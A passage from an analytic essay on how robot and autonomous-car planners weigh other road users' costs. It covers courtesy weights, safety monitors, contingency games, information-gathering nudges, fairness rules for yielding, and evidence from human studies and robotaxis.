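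Two further tests at the roundabout show that the method needs both of its parts. When the researchers removed β, so that the robot always relied on the game model, the robot collided with 25% of distracted drivers. When they kept β but used a model in which drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the override rate with cooperative drivers was 24.7, slightly worse than the standard monitor's. That model could not predict that drivers would make room for the robot, so the robot's confidence in it kept falling.

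Zero collisions in 20 encounters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The distracted drivers were inattentive from the start, so the robot had time to detect it. A driver who makes room and then looks down at her phone would be a harder test, because the adaptive monitor would already have narrowed its margin by the time she stopped responding. The standard monitor's guarantee covers this case, but the adaptive monitor's guarantee holds only if she stays within the predicted limits.

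Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adaptive monitor flagged significantly fewer of them as unsafe than the standard one did, although drivers still broke its limits. Even a monitor given in advance the hardest braking and steering each driver would use was more cautious than the real drivers.

None of these results include the other driver's costs. The monitor prevents collisions but gives the robot more freedom around drivers who have shown that they yield. A selfish planner can use that freedom to cut in front of them.

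### Preparing a plan for each possibility

A robot can keep its options open until it knows more, instead of falling back on caution. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver approaching a pedestrian who is in the middle of the road and may carry on or turn back. An experienced driver slows a little and is ready to pass on either side, because the pedestrian's intention will soon be obvious.

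A contingency game has one version of the person for each hypothesis θ about her goal. The robot prepares a plan for each version and minimises its average cost over them:

Σ b(θ) · C_R(U_R^θ, U_H^θ)

where b(θ) is the probability of each hypothesis. Each version of the person chooses the plan that is best for her, given the robot's plan for that version. The robot can't yet tell which version it has met, so its plans must all use the same controls until the *branching time*, when it expects to know.

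Suppose that in a lane merge there is a 60% chance that the driver is someone who gives her best response to the robot, and a 40% chance that she is someone who will hold her speed whatever the robot does. The robot can find out which by driving alongside her for another second, which would lower its own utility by 0.5 and leave hers unchanged.

| How the planner handles its doubt | What the robot does | Robot's expected cost | Her expected cost |
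|---|---|---|---|
| It bets on the likelier hypothesis | Cuts in close | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| It looks for one plan that suits both | Leaves a wide gap | 3 | 1 |
| It prepares a plan for each | Waits, then cuts in close if she will yield and leaves a wide gap if not | 2.3 | 4 |

The contingency plan avoids the likely collision and leaves the robot better off than the cautious plan does. But it leaves her 3 worse off, because a selfish robot that is sure she will yield gains nothing by leaving the wide gap. With a courtesy weight of 1, the robot would leave the wide gap in both branches and wouldn't need to wait.

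The two simpler planners in this table correspond to extreme branching times. One assumes the robot will be certain immediately, so it plans for the most likely hypothesis alone. The other assumes the robot will never be certain, so it needs a single plan that works for all the hypotheses. To estimate a branching time between these extremes, Peters and colleagues suppose that the person follows the predicted path for each hypothesis in turn, and calculate when the robot would become certain. With two hypotheses, they set the threshold at about 96% certainty.

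The simulations covered the jaywalking pedestrian and a highway scene in which a robot car overtakes a driver who may be about to change lane. Each run lasted six seconds, with 70 starting positions for each of the other road users and five levels of randomness in how people moved. Planners that made a single prediction failed significantly more often than the rest. Planners that considered several hypotheses failed in less than 1% of runs, and among these, contingency games did better on the planning objective than the planner that planned as if it would never learn more. The advantage depended on a good estimate of the branching time. Compared with using that estimate, planning as if certainty would always come at the next step gave worse results, and using the true branching time gave better ones.

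The simulated people always had one of the goals on the robot's list. The robot's plan has no branch for a pedestrian who stops in the road to pick up a dropped phone, so it would also need something like Tian and colleagues' confidence estimate. Adding goals to the list takes much more computation, because the work grows with the product of the number of possible goals for each person. Three goals each for four pedestrians make 81 combinations.

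### What it costs people to be tested

A robot can also act to speed up its learning. Sadigh and colleagues proposed such *information-gathering actions* for cars in 2016. In their later simulations, cars nudged into a driver's lane or braked in front of her to see how she reacted.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, developed a gentler kind of test. Their robot steers the interaction towards *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, it predicts the person's next action under each possible goal and adds up how much the predictions disagree:

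M = Σ D(prediction for goal i, prediction for goal j), over all pairs of goals

where D is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If every goal leads to the same next action, M is zero and watching her teaches the robot nothing.

In the main experiment, a robot and a simulated person took turns acting as they cooked one of 30 recipes together, and only the person knew which. Many recipes begin the same way. If she might be making a salad or a stew, the robot fetches ingredients that both need. Once those are on the table, she has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and the robot learns which dish it is. The robot looks four actions ahead and favours actions that are useful for many recipes, as well as actions that will help reveal which one she is making.

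A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake.

| Method | Extra steps by the robot and the person together |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Information gain, adapted from the 2016 method | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian inference without steering | 11.0 |

The new method usually stopped guessing wrongly by about the middle of the recipe. Ghose and colleagues also tried all four methods on a real robot arm, using two recipes and one of the researchers as the cook. The new method needed one extra step in one recipe and three in the other, while the other methods needed between seven and ten. The information-gain robot fetched an onion while the cook was making a smoothie. That robot's method was designed for cars, though, so a cooking task with many overlapping recipes may not show it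 at its best.

The study's closest measure of the tests' burden on the person is the number of extra steps, which doesn't show who did the extra work. In the kitchen, both the person and the robot benefit if the robot guesses correctly. But the researchers also used critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek, where getting the person to reveal her plan helped the robot catch her sooner.

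Suppose that in the lane merge the robot can nudge towards the driver, which lowers its own utility by 0.2. If she is attentive, she lifts off the accelerator, which lowers her utility by 1. If she hasn't seen the robot, she does nothing. The selfish robot then cuts in close if she reacted and leaves a wide gap if she didn't.

| Chance that she has not seen the robot | Does it nudge first? | Robot's expected cost | Her expected cost | Chance of a probable collision |
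|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No, it cuts in close | 2.45 | 6.7 | 5% |
| 5% | Yes | 1.3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 10% | No, it leaves a wide gap | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | Yes | 1.4 | 6.4 | 0 |

At 5%, the nudge removes the danger of a collision and causes her no loss on average. At 10%, the robot would have left a wide gap without the nudge, and the nudge makes her 5.4 worse off. The nudge itself accounts for an average of only 0.9 of that loss, and the rest comes from the robot learning that it can safely cut her off.

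If the courtesy term covers the whole encounter, including the nudge, a courtesy weight above about 0.3 stops the robot from nudging in either case. At a weight of 1, the robot would leave the wide gap whatever it learned, so the information would be useless.

This safeguard fails if the designer rewards the robot for reducing its uncertainty, as Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues did in 2018. If there is a 10% chance that she hasn't seen it, the nudge would remove 0.47 bits of uncertainty. With a courtesy weight of 1 and a bonus above about 2.3 per bit, the robot would disturb her to learn something that doesn't affect its plan. A safer design gives no bonus for information, so information counts only when it leads to better choices.

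The harm from small tests can also add up. If twenty robot cars each nudge a commuter once, the total harm to her is 20, as much as a probable collision in the table. A limit on the harm in each encounter would allow all twenty nudges.

### People who learn from earlier encounters

The models so far treat each encounter as the first, but someone who has been cut off a few times may stop braking. Suppose the driver always brakes the first time, and each close cut-in makes her 2 percentage points more likely to hold her speed at the next one (an invented figure). At the fifth encounter, the chance that she holds her speed is 8%, and the selfish robot would do better to leave a wide gap. If it keeps using its original model, its expected cost from cutting in close rises to 6.8 by the eleventh encounter.

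Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that a robot's influence on people fades with repeated interaction. Participants met a robot car 12 times in each of three simulated settings: a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The car played a leader-follower game with the goal of slowing them down. Participants earned points for making progress and lost points for collisions. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 took part online by choosing whether to yield or pass.

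Online participants passed the robot significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they rarely yielded even at first. The ten drivers got significantly further in all three settings. They had practised without the robot until they reached expert-level scores, so they probably didn't get further just because they had become better at using the simulator. However, nobody could get hurt in these experiments, so people may take longer to challenge a real car.

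The robot in this study had an unusual cost function, in which a collision added only 10, compared with 100 in the cost function it assumed for the driver. It could therefore rely on the driver to try harder than it did to avoid a crash. Because the robot was designed to hold drivers up, its fading influence was an improvement for the participants who stopped giving way.

Sagheb and colleagues treated it as a problem and proposed making the robot harder to predict. In their most successful version, the robot is rewarded for keeping the person unsure whether it wants to coordinate with her, for instance by avoiding a collision. They tested this with 11 people who crossed a drone's path 25 times with the standard planner and 25 times with the new one. The standard drone always gave way when someone came within a fixed distance, while the new one switched at random between a shorter and a longer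 distance.

The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away, so people gave way to it more. The study is weaker evidence that unpredictability kept the drone's influence from fading. The standard drone backed away more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the unpredictable drone may have just been more intimidating throughout.

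In 2025, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, replaced deliberate unpredictability with a model of how people adapt. It describes the person at two levels. Her current strategy, z, might be to drive defensively. Her rule, r, determines how she changes strategy in response to the robot. With x for the physical situation, the model is:

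her action = π(x, z)

her next strategy = g_short(x, u_R, u_H, z, r)

her next rule = g_long(x, u_R, u_H, r)

The robot observes x but has to infer z and r from what she does. It then chooses actions for their effect on all three. Earlier leader-follower planners are a special case in which her rule never changes. Solving the full problem is too slow in complicated settings, so designers have to simplify it. The unpredictable drone can be derived as one such simplification.

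The first test of the framework used simulated drivers who became aggressive after the robot had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and defensive again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the new robot slowed these drivers more and had fewer collisions than the leader-follower robot. But the new robot's list of hypotheses already included both kinds of behaviour.

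In a more demanding test with real people, 20 participants each drove alongside three robots, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One robot played the standard leader-follower game, one added random noise to it, and one used the new framework. The new robot slowed people significantly more than the others in both settings. It had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy robot on the highway. Participants found the new robot harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

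Here, too, the robot's goal was to slow people whose score depended on making progress, so it succeeded by lowering their scores. The researchers have in mind cars that discourage speeding, which could be worthwhile. But the same method would let a selfish robot keep cutting in without drivers ever learning to stop giving way.

A model of how people adapt can also be used to protect them. In the example above, a robot that models the driver's declining willingness to brake can stop cutting in before it causes a crash. It can also account for the harm that making her a more aggressive driver would do to everyone she meets later, which a courtesy term limited to the current encounter leaves out.

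### Do drivers minimise a cost at all?

All of these methods still describe a person as roughly minimising a cost function. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, reject that description for merging. They object that game-theoretic models assume people rationally maximise utility and don't communicate, when merging drivers are known to violate both assumptions. They also object to planners in which the human only reacts to the robot, since merging drivers influence each other.

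In their alternative, each driver has a plan for the next few seconds and a belief about where the other car is likely to go, based on its position, speed and acceleration. The plan and the belief together determine the risk of collision the driver perceives. As long as that risk stays between two personal thresholds, the driver sticks to the plan. If it rises above the upper threshold, she changes the plan just enough to get the risk under control. If it stays below the lower threshold for long enough, she returns to normal driving. Traffic rules and customs shift the thresholds, so one driver may act before the other even when both perceive the same risk.

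Siebinga and colleagues compared the model with 990 merges by nine pairs of people in a driving simulator. The participants could accelerate and brake but not steer, and were told to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision. They tended to hold one level of acceleration, then switch to another. The model reproduced this pattern, and the numbers of collisions were close, at 29 and 28. The researchers had fitted each driver's thresholds to data from the same experiment, so the results are stronger evidence that the model can describe those drivers than that it can predict new ones. The instructions may also have encouraged the drivers to do nothing until they had to.

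If people do drive this way, planners that rely on the influence gradient have a problem. In the braking problem, a driver who minimises her cost brakes a little as soon as the robot moves towards her lane, but a driver with a risk threshold might not react at all until the robot is well into her lane, and then brake firmly. A planner that tests for a small reaction to a small nudge would detect none from the second driver and could classify her as distracted.

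Defenders of game-theoretic planning can reply that the model only has to predict people well enough, not describe how they think. Schwarting and colleagues predicted recorded merges more accurately when they modeled drivers as players who react to one another. Games between equal players also represent mutual influence, so the objection that the model leaves it out applies mainly to leader-follower games. A robot that estimates its confidence in the model can become more cautious around drivers the model predicts poorly.

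The planner can also drop the assumption and keep most of its structure. Let g be any model of how she responds, including one based on risk thresholds. The robot can then minimise

C_R(U_R, g(U_R)) + λ · max(0, C_H(U_R, g(U_R)) − C_H^ref)

This still accounts for the robot's influence on her and penalises the robot for the harm, but no longer requires her response to minimise C_H. The 2024 model's speed would be an obstacle. It took 2.6 seconds on average to simulate a 14.2-second encounter. At that rate, looking two seconds ahead would take about 0.4 seconds for each plan the robot considered.

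This solution leaves open where C_H comes from, since IRL still assumes that drivers roughly minimise a cost. If a driver tolerates a car drifting towards her until the risk crosses a threshold, IRL will infer from her lack of reaction that she doesn't mind, when she may have been uncomfortable the whole time. The criticism is more serious for the courtesy term than for prediction, because a robot can check its predictions against what she does next but can't check its estimate of how much she minds in a similar way.

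## Setting the trade-off and testing it with people

However well a robot predicts people, someone has to choose its courtesy weight, SVO angle or cap, and the choice affects how it behaves. In the lane merge, for example, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 turns a close cut-in into a wide gap.

### Where the number could come from

One way to set λ is to learn it from recordings of human driving. A driver who leaves a wide gap when he could have cut in close must have a λ above 0.4, and if he could also have merged behind, it must be below 2. With enough choices like these, a researcher can estimate λ, which is roughly how Sun and colleagues learned a courtesy weight from highway data. But the choices only determine λ multiplied by the scale of the other driver's costs. If we double all her costs, the estimate of λ halves, and a robot that uses the new costs and the new λ behaves as before. A robot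 can therefore learn from recordings to be as considerate as the drivers in them, but we can't use the recordings to judge whether those drivers are considerate enough.

Passengers may not want a car that copies them either. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a second session, the students rode as passengers while the car handled some of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. They didn't know that their own driving was among the four. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that nobody would recognise it.

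The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but most thought they were choosing their own. In each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, and between 46% and 67% failed to identify their real one. The preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tasks, changing lanes with another car approaching fast and turning left at a traffic light. Using one setting for every situation may therefore be too crude.

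This was a small study, mostly of 18- to 24-year-olds, in a simulator that didn't move. It is also more informative about passengers than about other road users. Nine of the ten measures of defensiveness concerned speed, braking or the distance to the car ahead, and only one concerned the space left for a driver behind. A passenger who wants to feel safe may prefer a car that delays everyone else. Basu and colleagues give good reason not to learn a passenger's preferences from his own driving, but they did not survey other road users.

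In practice, companies set the trade-off, as Waymo did when it made its cars more assertive. Engineers can try a setting in many situations before adopting it, and can fit it to the robot's job. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (Sakamoto and Takeuchi, 2026) suggests that a guide robot in a hotel or airport might need to be more considerate than one that advertises in a shopping mall. The example also shows the conflict of interest, since a persistent robot benefits the advertiser but not the shoppers it pesters.

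A designer could instead ask the people who have to share the road about trade-offs, which would put both parties' costs on one scale. If drivers say they would rather lose 12 seconds (an invented figure) than brake hard for a merging car, the designer can count one hard brake as 12 seconds of a passenger's time. The answers would also help settle whether a driver's cost for being cut off should be 6 or 1,006.

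The answers will depend heavily on the question, though. In *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, Jiang, Xie and Evans (2023) took courtesy levels for some of their simulated cars from an earlier survey that asked 182 people about a car forced to kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 1 (minimise pedestrian casualties), the average answer was 0.75 for what such a car should do and 0.58 for what it will do. Neither number measures how long people think a passenger should wait so that a stranger needn't brake.

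Setting the trade-off by law gives everyone on the road at least an indirect say. Law suits caps better than weights, because an inspector at the roadside can measure how hard a car made somebody brake but can't see which weight λ its software uses. Law can also supply the reference case by stating who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the braking rates in their safety formula.

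Recent interventions in the United States have been blunter. Hogan reports that California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a string of incidents. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its cars to correct how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

A designer can combine these sources. Suppose the law forbids a robot from adding more than 5 to another driver's cost, which rules out the close cut-in. The robot then leaves a wide gap at every λ from 0 to 2, so the designer no longer needs a precise value for λ.

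### Courtesy to one person at another's expense

Suppose the lane merge also involves a second driver, behind the robot, who loses 3 if the robot slows down to merge behind the first driver. The robot's other options don't affect him. The totals below use the robot-absent reference and a courtesy weight of 2.5.

| Robot's action | Robot's own cost | Added to her cost | Added to his cost | Total if only she counts | Total if both count |
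|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 1 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Cut in with a wide gap | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Merge behind | 5 | 0 | 3 | **5** | 12.5 |
| Make room | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that is courteous only to her merges behind, which leaves her better off by 1 and him worse off by 3. A robot that is courteous to both of them leaves the wide gap. At λ = 3, leaving the wide gap ties with making room, and at any higher weight the robot makes room, so it never slows him down.

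Giving way can also endanger the driver behind. In 48 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in six of those the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. A driver who runs into a yielding car has usually followed too closely or looked away. Even so, a planner that accounts only for the pedestrian in front will ignore the risk that stopping poses to everybody else.

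Driverless cars can also disturb people who are not on the road. The Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes Santa Monica residents who complain of round-the-clock beeping and humming as Waymos pull into charging stations. The city demanded that the lots close for part of each day, Waymo sued, and the city countersued. None of the planners in the earlier sections has a term for disturbing neighbours' sleep.

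When the robot's choice affects several people, the designer has to decide how to combine their losses. Suppose the cars behind her have closed up, so the robot can only cut in close or merge behind them all, and merging behind would give each of eight drivers a loss of 1. At λ = 1, adding up the losses gives a total of 7 for cutting in close and 13 for merging behind, so the robot cuts her off. If only the largest individual loss counts, the totals are 7 and 6, and the robot merges behind. This second rule keeps her from taking a large loss to spare others small ones, but the robot would still merge behind if that made eight hundred drivers wait.

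Jiang and colleagues compared such rules on a simulated freeway with three stretches where traffic joins and leaves, and a work zone. All the cars were automated. When one asked to change lanes, the car that would end up behind it decided whether to yield, using one of these rules:

- **Adding up:** yield if the other car gains at least as much speed as this one loses.
- **Limiting the worst:** yield if the slower of the two cars ends up no slower than the slower one was before.
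- **Equalising:** yield if doing so brings the two speeds no further, overall, from the current average for all traffic.

The two rules can lead to different decisions. If yielding would speed the other car up from 3 to 8 metres per second and slow this one from 15 to 7, their combined speed would fall by 3, so this car would not yield under the first rule. It would yield under the second, because the lower of the two speeds would rise from 3 to 7.

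Each rule ran for ten simulated hours at each of three traffic levels. The table gives average speeds in heavy traffic, in metres per second, for three lanes that jammed when nobody yielded.

| Rule | First junction, right lane | Work zone, right lane | Last junction, middle lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yield | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Adding up | 29.5 | 27.2 | 29.9 |
| Limiting the worst | 28.9 | 25.5 | 29.5 |
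| Equalising | 24.0 | 24.9 | 24.4 |

Adding up did best of the three rules on average speed, on safety (how hard the yielding car had to brake to avoid a collision) and on fairness. Jiang and colleagues measured fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all speeds are equal. The equalising rule produced the least equal speeds in heavy traffic because of a feedback loop. When the average speed was low, letting a car in would have raised that car's speed above the average, so the rule blocked it. This made congestion worse and lowered the average further, so the rule blocked cars more often.

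This is good evidence against equalising to a moving average, but weaker evidence against limiting the worst harm. Jiang and colleagues call it unsurprising that a rule based on gaining speed produced the highest speeds. Their fairness measure also compares speeds, so it would not count the harm to a driver who keeps up with traffic but repeatedly has to brake hard. In the three lanes above, limiting the worst harm was only 0.4 to 1.7 metres per second slower than adding up.

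Jiang and colleagues also simulated cars with fixed courtesy levels. Traffic flowed less well when the levels varied from car to car than when every car had the average of those levels. In one or two of every ten runs, no car yielded, and cars waiting to change lanes averaged less than 5 metres per second. They suggest that a few very discourteous cars let a queue build up, after which yielding became too disadvantageous even for the courteous ones. If they are right, a shared minimum level of courtesy may matter more than a high average, which counts against letting each owner choose a setting.

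### Exploiting a considerate robot

A robot that responds to people's losses gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose λ is 1 and the driver leads the robot to estimate her loss from the wide gap as 3 instead of 1, perhaps by honking and swerving whenever a robot leaves her a gap of that size. The four totals become 7, 6, 5 and 6, so the robot merges behind her. She saves 1 as a result, while the robot's passenger loses 2.

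Any estimate above 2 would have worked. Under a cap of 1, any estimate above 1 is enough, because it rules out the wide gap. A cap therefore stops a company from gaining by exaggerating its passenger's hurry, but people outside the car can exploit it more easily.

Pedestrians don't need to exaggerate if they know the car will stop. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate this with a simple game in which a pedestrian scores −1 for waiting, 1 for crossing safely and −1,000 for being hit. Crossing is the better choice only if the chance that the car stops is above 99.8%. An automated car that always yields would give her that certainty, which few human drivers do.

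They tested the idea with 36 people, who delivered pizzas on foot across a busy street in virtual reality. Two waves of traffic passed with a gap of about three seconds between them. Participants could cross in front of the second wave or wait for it to pass, and in the urgent trials only those who crossed early earned a bonus. The first vehicle of the second wave was either automated or human-driven. The researchers told participants that automated vehicles always yielded and that human drivers might not.

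Participants had a predicted 73% chance of crossing early in front of an automated vehicle and a 26% chance in front of a human driver. They could also signal to human drivers, half of whom then stopped. When Şahin and colleagues considered only encounters in which the human driver would also stop, the figures were 71% and 72%. People therefore seem to cross early in front of automated vehicles because the risk is lower, not because there is no driver. The second comparison is less reliable because it left out everyone who had stepped in front of a human driver without knowing whether the car would stop.

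The participants were mostly young, and if they crashed in the game, they lost only a small bonus. On a real street, a pedestrian who counts on the car to stop may be wrong. The Los Angeles Times column mentions a Waymo travelling at 17 mph that braked hard when a nine-year-old darted into the road near a school. It still hit the child, who was not seriously injured.

The designer can limit exploitation by capping what the robot will give up, as the inconvenience budget in the section on caps does. If the robot in the lane merge may not accept a cost to itself above 4, it can't merge behind the other driver, so she gains nothing by making it believe that the wide gap costs her 3. If she exaggerates so much that the estimate goes above 4, the robot cuts in close. But a driver who really does lose 3 can't get the robot to merge behind her either. The designer could also use the average driver's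 costs instead of estimating hers. She would then have no reason to exaggerate, but a nervous driver would get no extra consideration.

A limit on how courteous a car must be can never permit it to hit somebody who steps out in front of it. Şahin and colleagues cite a proposal that automated cars should intrude slightly on pedestrians' personal space, so that frequent mild discomfort, rather than the rare crash, deters people from stepping out. This would deliberately cause the kind of harm that a courtesy term is meant to prevent, and it would affect slow walkers as well as people who exploit the car's caution.

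Reciprocity is another possible answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that automated cars could earn credits by yielding and spend them later when they need a gap. They also note that owners might abuse this by having a car slow down on purpose to open an attractive gap, then selling it. They suggest charging the car for the delay it causes, but concede that this would not be easy. Extending the scheme to human drivers and pedestrians would mean identifying strangers and recording how they behave, which many people would find worse than the original problem.

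Enforcement has some experimental support. In the pizza game, the predicted chance of crossing early was 38% when participants were alone and 16% when a police officer was present, although the officer intervened in only half of those trials. The effect did not differ significantly between automated and human-driven vehicles. Police could also deal with attacks on robots. In one crash that Understanding AI reviewed, an SUV cut off a Waymo and, once it had stopped, backed into it twice. A driver who only honks to get a bigger gap would be much harder to prosecute.

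### A test procedure

Most of the planners in the earlier sections have faced only simulated people, who often behave as the planner's own model predicts. A test with real people could work like this:

1. State the reference case before anyone takes part, and run it. If the reference is a road without the robot, each participant also makes the same journey without it.
2. Measure how much later she arrives, how hard she brakes and how far her path bends, compared with the reference runs. Take the same measurements for other people nearby.
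3. Ask her how she judged the encounter.
4. Repeat it often enough to see whether she adapts.
5. Include people who are not paying attention.

The reference could also be what a careful human driver would do in the robot's place. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* describes ReD (Reference Driver), a model that Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology. It simulates how a careful and competent driver judges what others intend and chooses between braking and swerving, and it includes a 0.2-second pause for moving a foot between pedals. If such a driver would leave a wide gap in the lane merge, the reference cost is 1. The robot is then responsible only for the additional 5 from a close cut-in, and it leaves the wide gap at any λ above 0.4. However, Waymo built ReD to judge how well its cars avoid collisions, and a model of politeness would need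 different data.

Sakamoto and Takeuchi's experiment shows the value of measuring paths and repeating the encounter. Their virtual robot handed out objects and approached people who might want one. A consideration parameter, ψ, set how quickly it backed off from people who seemed uninterested. Twenty-three students took part in virtual reality, and in each trial they walked eight times to a pole beyond the robot and twice to the robot itself. The path deviation in the table is the average of |sin α|, where α is the angle between a student's direction of movement and the direction to the pole, so a straight walk has a deviation of zero.

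| Robot | Path deviation | Probability that deviation increased during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Low consideration (ψ = 0.001) | 0.29 | 96.2% |
| Medium (ψ = 0.005) | 0.22 | 71.9% |
| High (ψ = 0.01) | 0.21 | 36.8% |
| Random walk | 0.20 | 76.9% |

The least considerate robot made students deviate significantly more than the others. The students probably also gave it more room as the trial went on, which a single encounter would not have shown. Doubling ψ from 0.005 to 0.01 made no significant difference, so more consideration may bring little benefit beyond a certain point.

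The robot that wandered at random disturbed the students no more than the considerate robots did, but they had to walk about three times as far to get an object from it. Measuring only disturbance would not have shown that it was less helpful. The results come from 54 trials, which the main comparison treated as independent even though some students completed up to three. Sakamoto and Takeuchi did not try to find the best value of ψ.

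Ratings and measurements can conflict. Goyal and colleagues' first study compared five ways of controlling a robot as 45 people met it head-on in a hallway two metres wide. The researchers recorded how long before the closest point the person and robot were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart, and the robot's share of the avoidance.

| How the robot signalled | Seconds in advance | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
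|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced the passing side that was emerging | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Chose a side to suit the person | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Chose a side at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| No signal | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Signalled its destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

Even the best of these robots did less than a quarter of the work of resolving conflicts. It was also slow, with a top speed of 0.33 metres per second. The researchers calculated its share by comparing each change of speed or direction with what would have happened if the robot had carried on as before. A robot that heads straight for someone and then turns aside can get credit for resolving a conflict it created. The courtesy term has the same weakness when its reference is the robot continuing as before.

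Participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was trying to go, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the five versions, although the times in the table differ by a factor of twenty. The second study tested three of the versions with 45 people who listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. Their ratings did not differ significantly between robots either, but people were on course to pass comfortably 2.35 seconds in advance with the best robot and 0.81 seconds in advance with the one that gave no signal. A questionnaire alone would have missed this difference, which distracted people are least able to report. However, Goyal and colleagues chose these measures after collecting the data, so another study should confirm the results.

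Tests should also look for harms that the cost function leaves out. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) built 550 simulated scenes in which a robot could reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking a social norm, such as waiting in a queue, giving way or staying out of a private room. The instructions never mentioned the norm, but the robot's camera view contained clues to it. The planners were three large AI models that work with images and text: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro.

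| What the planner was told about the norm | Goal reached and norm kept | Norm kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| The specific rule | 50.6% | 63.8% |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but usually broke the norm. A description of the relevant objects and people, with no mention of any rule, raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it general norms from a database raised compliance only to 24.5%. The planner apparently already had information about the norms but failed to detect when one applied.

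These planners do not solve games, and newer models may do better. Zhao and colleagues scored whether a robot broke a norm, not how much anyone minded. But a game-theoretic planner has a similar limitation, since it accounts only for the harms its designer has listed. Stating the rule did not fully solve the problem either. As the hints became more specific, the share of trials that failed because the planner sacrificed either the norm or the goal for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%, so it still needed a sensible trade-off between the two.

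### Evidence from robotaxis on the road

Robotaxis already encounter far more people than any laboratory study could. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo's cars drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months its review covers. According to Waymo's own figures through the end of 2025, its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

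These figures are reassuring about safety but are weak evidence of courtesy. A car that cuts in close, relying on the other driver to brake, causes no crash as long as she does. Crash statistics also leave out ordinary delays. For example, Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a passenger was stuck for 50 minutes behind a cluster of Waymos.

The evidence that Waymo's cars have become pushier is mostly anecdotal. The Eschaton blog post *About That Safety Thing* (2025) quotes a press article that says the cars were once "the most polite drivers on the road" but now bend traffic laws and get impatient with pedestrians. This closely matches what Katherine Bindley told WRVO, so the two accounts may not be independent. Neither reports how often other people had to brake or wait.

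Outside observers also struggle to tell why a car pushes in. In Potter's fuller account of the Waymo that tried to pass a police roadblock on a California freeway, the car came up to a line of stopped traffic, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, until an officer swerved into the gap. Either a selfish cost function or a failure to recognise the roadblock could produce this behaviour. Engineers could find out which by replaying the scene in simulation with a higher courtesy weight. If the car still edged forward, it had probably failed to recognise the roadblock.

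Robotaxi companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Their cars have to track the vehicles around them to drive, so the companies could report how often other drivers brake hard just after a robotaxi moves in front of them, and how often they do so after a human driver merges at the same place.
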